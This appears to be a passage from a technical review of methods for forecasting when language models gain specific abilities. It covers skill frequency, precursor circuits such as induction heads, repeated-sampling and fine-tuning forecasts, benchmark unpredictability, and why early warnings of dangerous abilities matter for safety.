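Michaud and colleagues suggested predicting when a model will learn a skill based on how often the skill is used. This would involve estimating the skill's frequency and comparing it with the frequencies of skills whose learning times are known.

Suppose quantum A helps with one token in a million, and a model learns it after 10 billion tokens, when it has seen 10,000 relevant examples. Quantum B helps with one token in ten million. If the two are equally hard and the network learns them independently, B also takes 10,000 examples, or 100 billion tokens. The required model size depends instead on B's rank, which is about 8.4 times A's at the exponent measured on the Pythia models, so a network needs about 8.4 times as many parameters to have room for B.

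Competition and prerequisites change the answer even if B's frequency is known exactly. The table applies results from earlier sections to the same example.

| Assumption | Tokens needed for B |
|---|---|
| B is independent and as hard as A | 100 billion |
| Learning time grows with rarity as in the 500-subtask parity runs | 65 billion |
| A delays B as in the two-task run that showed the Domino effect | about 20 billion |
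| B has a prerequisite that itself takes 300 billion tokens | more than 300 billion |

The share of tokens may also be the wrong thing to measure. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small transformers on a fixed task and diluted its examples with different kinds of filler. When the filler was random tokens, cutting the task's share eightfold did not change the learning time. When the filler was 24 other copying skills, so that the network always had something else to learn, the learning time rose faster than 1/p at low shares, where p is the task's share. Below a certain share, the network could not keep the skill after learning it. Dong concludes that the relevant quantity is the task's share of the gradient, measured against whatever the network is still learning. Estimating that share for a future model would require knowing what else the model will be learning at the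 time.

Skills also differ in difficulty. In their parity task, Baherwani and colleagues varied how many input bits each output depended on. Every output appeared equally often, but with 32 input bits, transformers learned only the outputs that depended on very few or nearly all of the bits, and made no progress on those in between.

More basically, nobody can identify the quantum whose frequency they need. The gradient method of Michaud and colleagues sorted into groups 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. It can therefore find only skills that the model has, but a forecast concerns a skill that no available model has. The frequencies are also imprecise. The sizes of the groups fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theoretical prediction of −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. For a quantum a million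 times rarer than the most common one, a slope of −1.24 implies a rank of about 69,000 and a slope of −1.08 implies about 350,000, a fivefold difference in the required model size.

Facts are probably the best available substitute for skills, because researchers can count how often a text mentions them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, from early in training onwards, a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. But the relationship is statistical and doesn't hold for every fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned 8 per cent of the facts that appeared one to ten times in a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

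*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) explains that there is no fixed number of exposures after which a model knows a fact, partly because the model can sometimes infer the answer, or make a good guess, from other facts. The study therefore measures how the probability of correct recall changes with the number of exposures. Frequency can help predict whether a model will recall a fact, but not exactly when it will learn it. Prediction is harder still for an ability such as long multiplication, because there is no particular phrase whose occurrences can be counted.

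### Forecasting from a precursor inside the network

Another approach is to watch for a part of the mechanism that forms earlier. The previous-token head is a good candidate because an induction head depends on it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 45 one- or two-layer transformers on an artificial language. Thirty differed only in their random seed. The other 15 could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

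The 30 networks learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head formed earlier in every run, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training time needed to learn the skill. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the correct step in all 15 of the other runs. This improves on ignoring the precursor, but the timing varied little between runs, so always guessing the middle of the range would have been wrong by at most 875 steps.

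Two simpler signals did worse. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but gave only 50 steps of warning. The networks' outputs also improved slightly before the jump, as expected under the parallel account, but this improvement had no relation to when the jump came (a correlation of −0.03).

Howe then built a language in which the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction. In ten runs where induction could not develop, the previous-token head still formed, so all ten forecasts were false alarms. An early signal can evidently come from a mechanism that develops because it helps with another task. Requiring both the head and a slight improvement in copying removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning in the runs that did learn induction.

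The fixed delay of 975 steps did not hold under other settings either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the warning came fairly consistently at 84 per cent of the time to induction, and in five new runs induction fell within the range predicted from this proportion.

Dong applied a similar rule to public language models. After fitting it to five Pythia models, Dong predicted when induction would form in six others, with a median error of 5 per cent. Predicting the same point in training for every model might have been nearly as accurate, because five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, and Howe found that the Pythia models he checked all acquired induction after about the same number of tokens.

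These forecasts work because researchers already knew how induction heads are built. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, without a set of blocked runs to reveal false alarms.

### Measuring very low success rates

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, an ordinary benchmark records a zero. Repeated sampling can measure the difference between that model and one that never succeeds, even when the mechanism is unknown.

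The most extensive test is by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They gave Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters many attempts at school and competition mathematics problems. They then fitted the chance of at least one success in k attempts with

−log(success rate) = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is training computation and E, A and a depend on k. To test the formula, they hid the results of the most expensive models and tried to predict the largest one from the rest. On the school problems, forecasts for one or 100 attempts were reliable only if the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's computation. For 10,000 attempts, the factor was about 30. Even then, the error for one or 100 attempts was around 10 per cent of the logarithm. For a true success rate of 1 per cent, this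 would mean a forecast of anywhere between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the underlying method, PassUntil. The researchers sample answers to a question until one or two pass, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimate the success rate as passes divided by attempts. They used results from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion.

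| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, first model series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives the first result, which is by far the best of the four. That result depends on fitting each question separately, since a single curve for the whole test was off by 9 per cent. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used in the fit. Still, the film task is a standard example of an emergent ability, and the small models were already improving at it steadily when an ordinary test would have shown no progress. This is good evidence that at least some emergent abilities can be detected before they show up on ordinary tests.

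Performance was harder to predict on eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, and Hu and colleagues fitted curves only after they had the results. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 attempts, so there was too little data to fit.

Hu and colleagues proved that combining several reasoning steps would not explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits overall performance, so growth slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a network may have two circuits for the same task, and that the circuit that works better in small models improves more slowly with size.

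For example, let N be a model's size as a multiple of the smallest model's size. Suppose one circuit succeeds with probability e^(−10N^(−0.1)) and the other with probability e^(−40N^(−0.6)).

| Model size | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.036% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 8% |

Up to size 10, nearly all the successes come from the first circuit. Extending its curve would give a forecast of 0.18 per cent at size 100, but the actual rate would be over 40 times higher. The forecast would fail even with accurate early data and a smooth curve, because the first circuit hardly matters at that size. Hu and colleagues stress that they have not shown that two such circuits exist. Their fit to the curves is weak evidence, because a formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits better.

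Guessing can also produce a misleading signal. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce those titles by chance.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

Repeated sampling works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) take models that perform no better than chance and fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples of the task. They find that the ability then appears at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in a weaker model, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker models.

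To turn this into a forecast, they describe performance as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, and as rising in a straight line after that:

performance = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

They model the threshold E as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples D, using E = k(log D)^a + c. After fitting all the constants together, they set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

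They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and tested it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one, which was their criterion for success. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict.

| Benchmark | Furthest successful forecast, in training computation |
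|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times ahead |

Forecasts from earlier checkpoints failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded, so exactly how far ahead forecasts work depends partly on luck.

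A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also allow a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues used the method to predict when LLaMA 2 models would start to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that this would happen at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, and estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta did not train a larger LLaMA 2 model.

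The results show that models that perform at chance can differ in how close they are to an ability, which counts against a strict reading of the single-quantum account. Snell and colleagues do not know, however, whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a missing part. If the model already has most of the components, a few hundred examples might be enough to teach it the last one, even if it learns that one abruptly.

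Some of the improvement does not come from the ability. A fine-tuned model can score 2.6 per cent on GSM8K without doing any arithmetic, by learning to always give the most common answer in the training set. Snell and colleagues add a constant to their formula to account for such gains.

### Why benchmark scores remain hard to predict

A model's benchmark scores may not follow a simple curve even when they are well above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, got worse, rose before falling, fluctuated or showed no trend. Sudden jumps were only one of these patterns, so unpredictable scores alone are not evidence for quanta.

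The pattern also depended on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because probability moves among the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) suggest predicting every wrong option separately for each question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

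The link Du and colleagues found between loss and ability is more encouraging. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on later work in which the link held even across different architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. This makes loss a good basis for comparing designs. But researchers cannot use the link to tell which abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has reached, and Lourie and colleagues warn that even extrapolating the loss itself compounds small errors.

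Loss can stop predicting ability when the training data change. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a billion-parameter language model continued training on a small set of documents for 100 epochs. Its loss on the documents fell and then levelled off, but its recall of their facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, address an easier problem. They use thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that the better models reach with a given amount of training computation. When they fitted this score boundary to earlier models, the share of later models that fell below it was within 2 percentage points of the expected share on four of six benchmarks. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising because better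 methods let newer models get more out of the same computation, and a forecast based on computation alone misses such improvements.

### The importance of early signs for safety

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) discusses the safety problem that arises because developers can predict a larger model's average loss quite well, but not which particular abilities it will have. Some of those abilities could be dangerous, such as writing malicious software or helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers and governments need time to prepare safeguards. If such an ability improves gradually, tests on smaller models can provide a warning. If it depends on one missing part, a smaller model can fail every test even though the next model will succeed, so those failures provide little reassurance. False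 alarms are also a problem, since they can lead developers to restrict a harmless model or ignore the next warning.

A model can also have a harmful behaviour that it shows too rarely for a test to catch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method applies to wider use of the same model, so it cannot predict what a larger model will learn.
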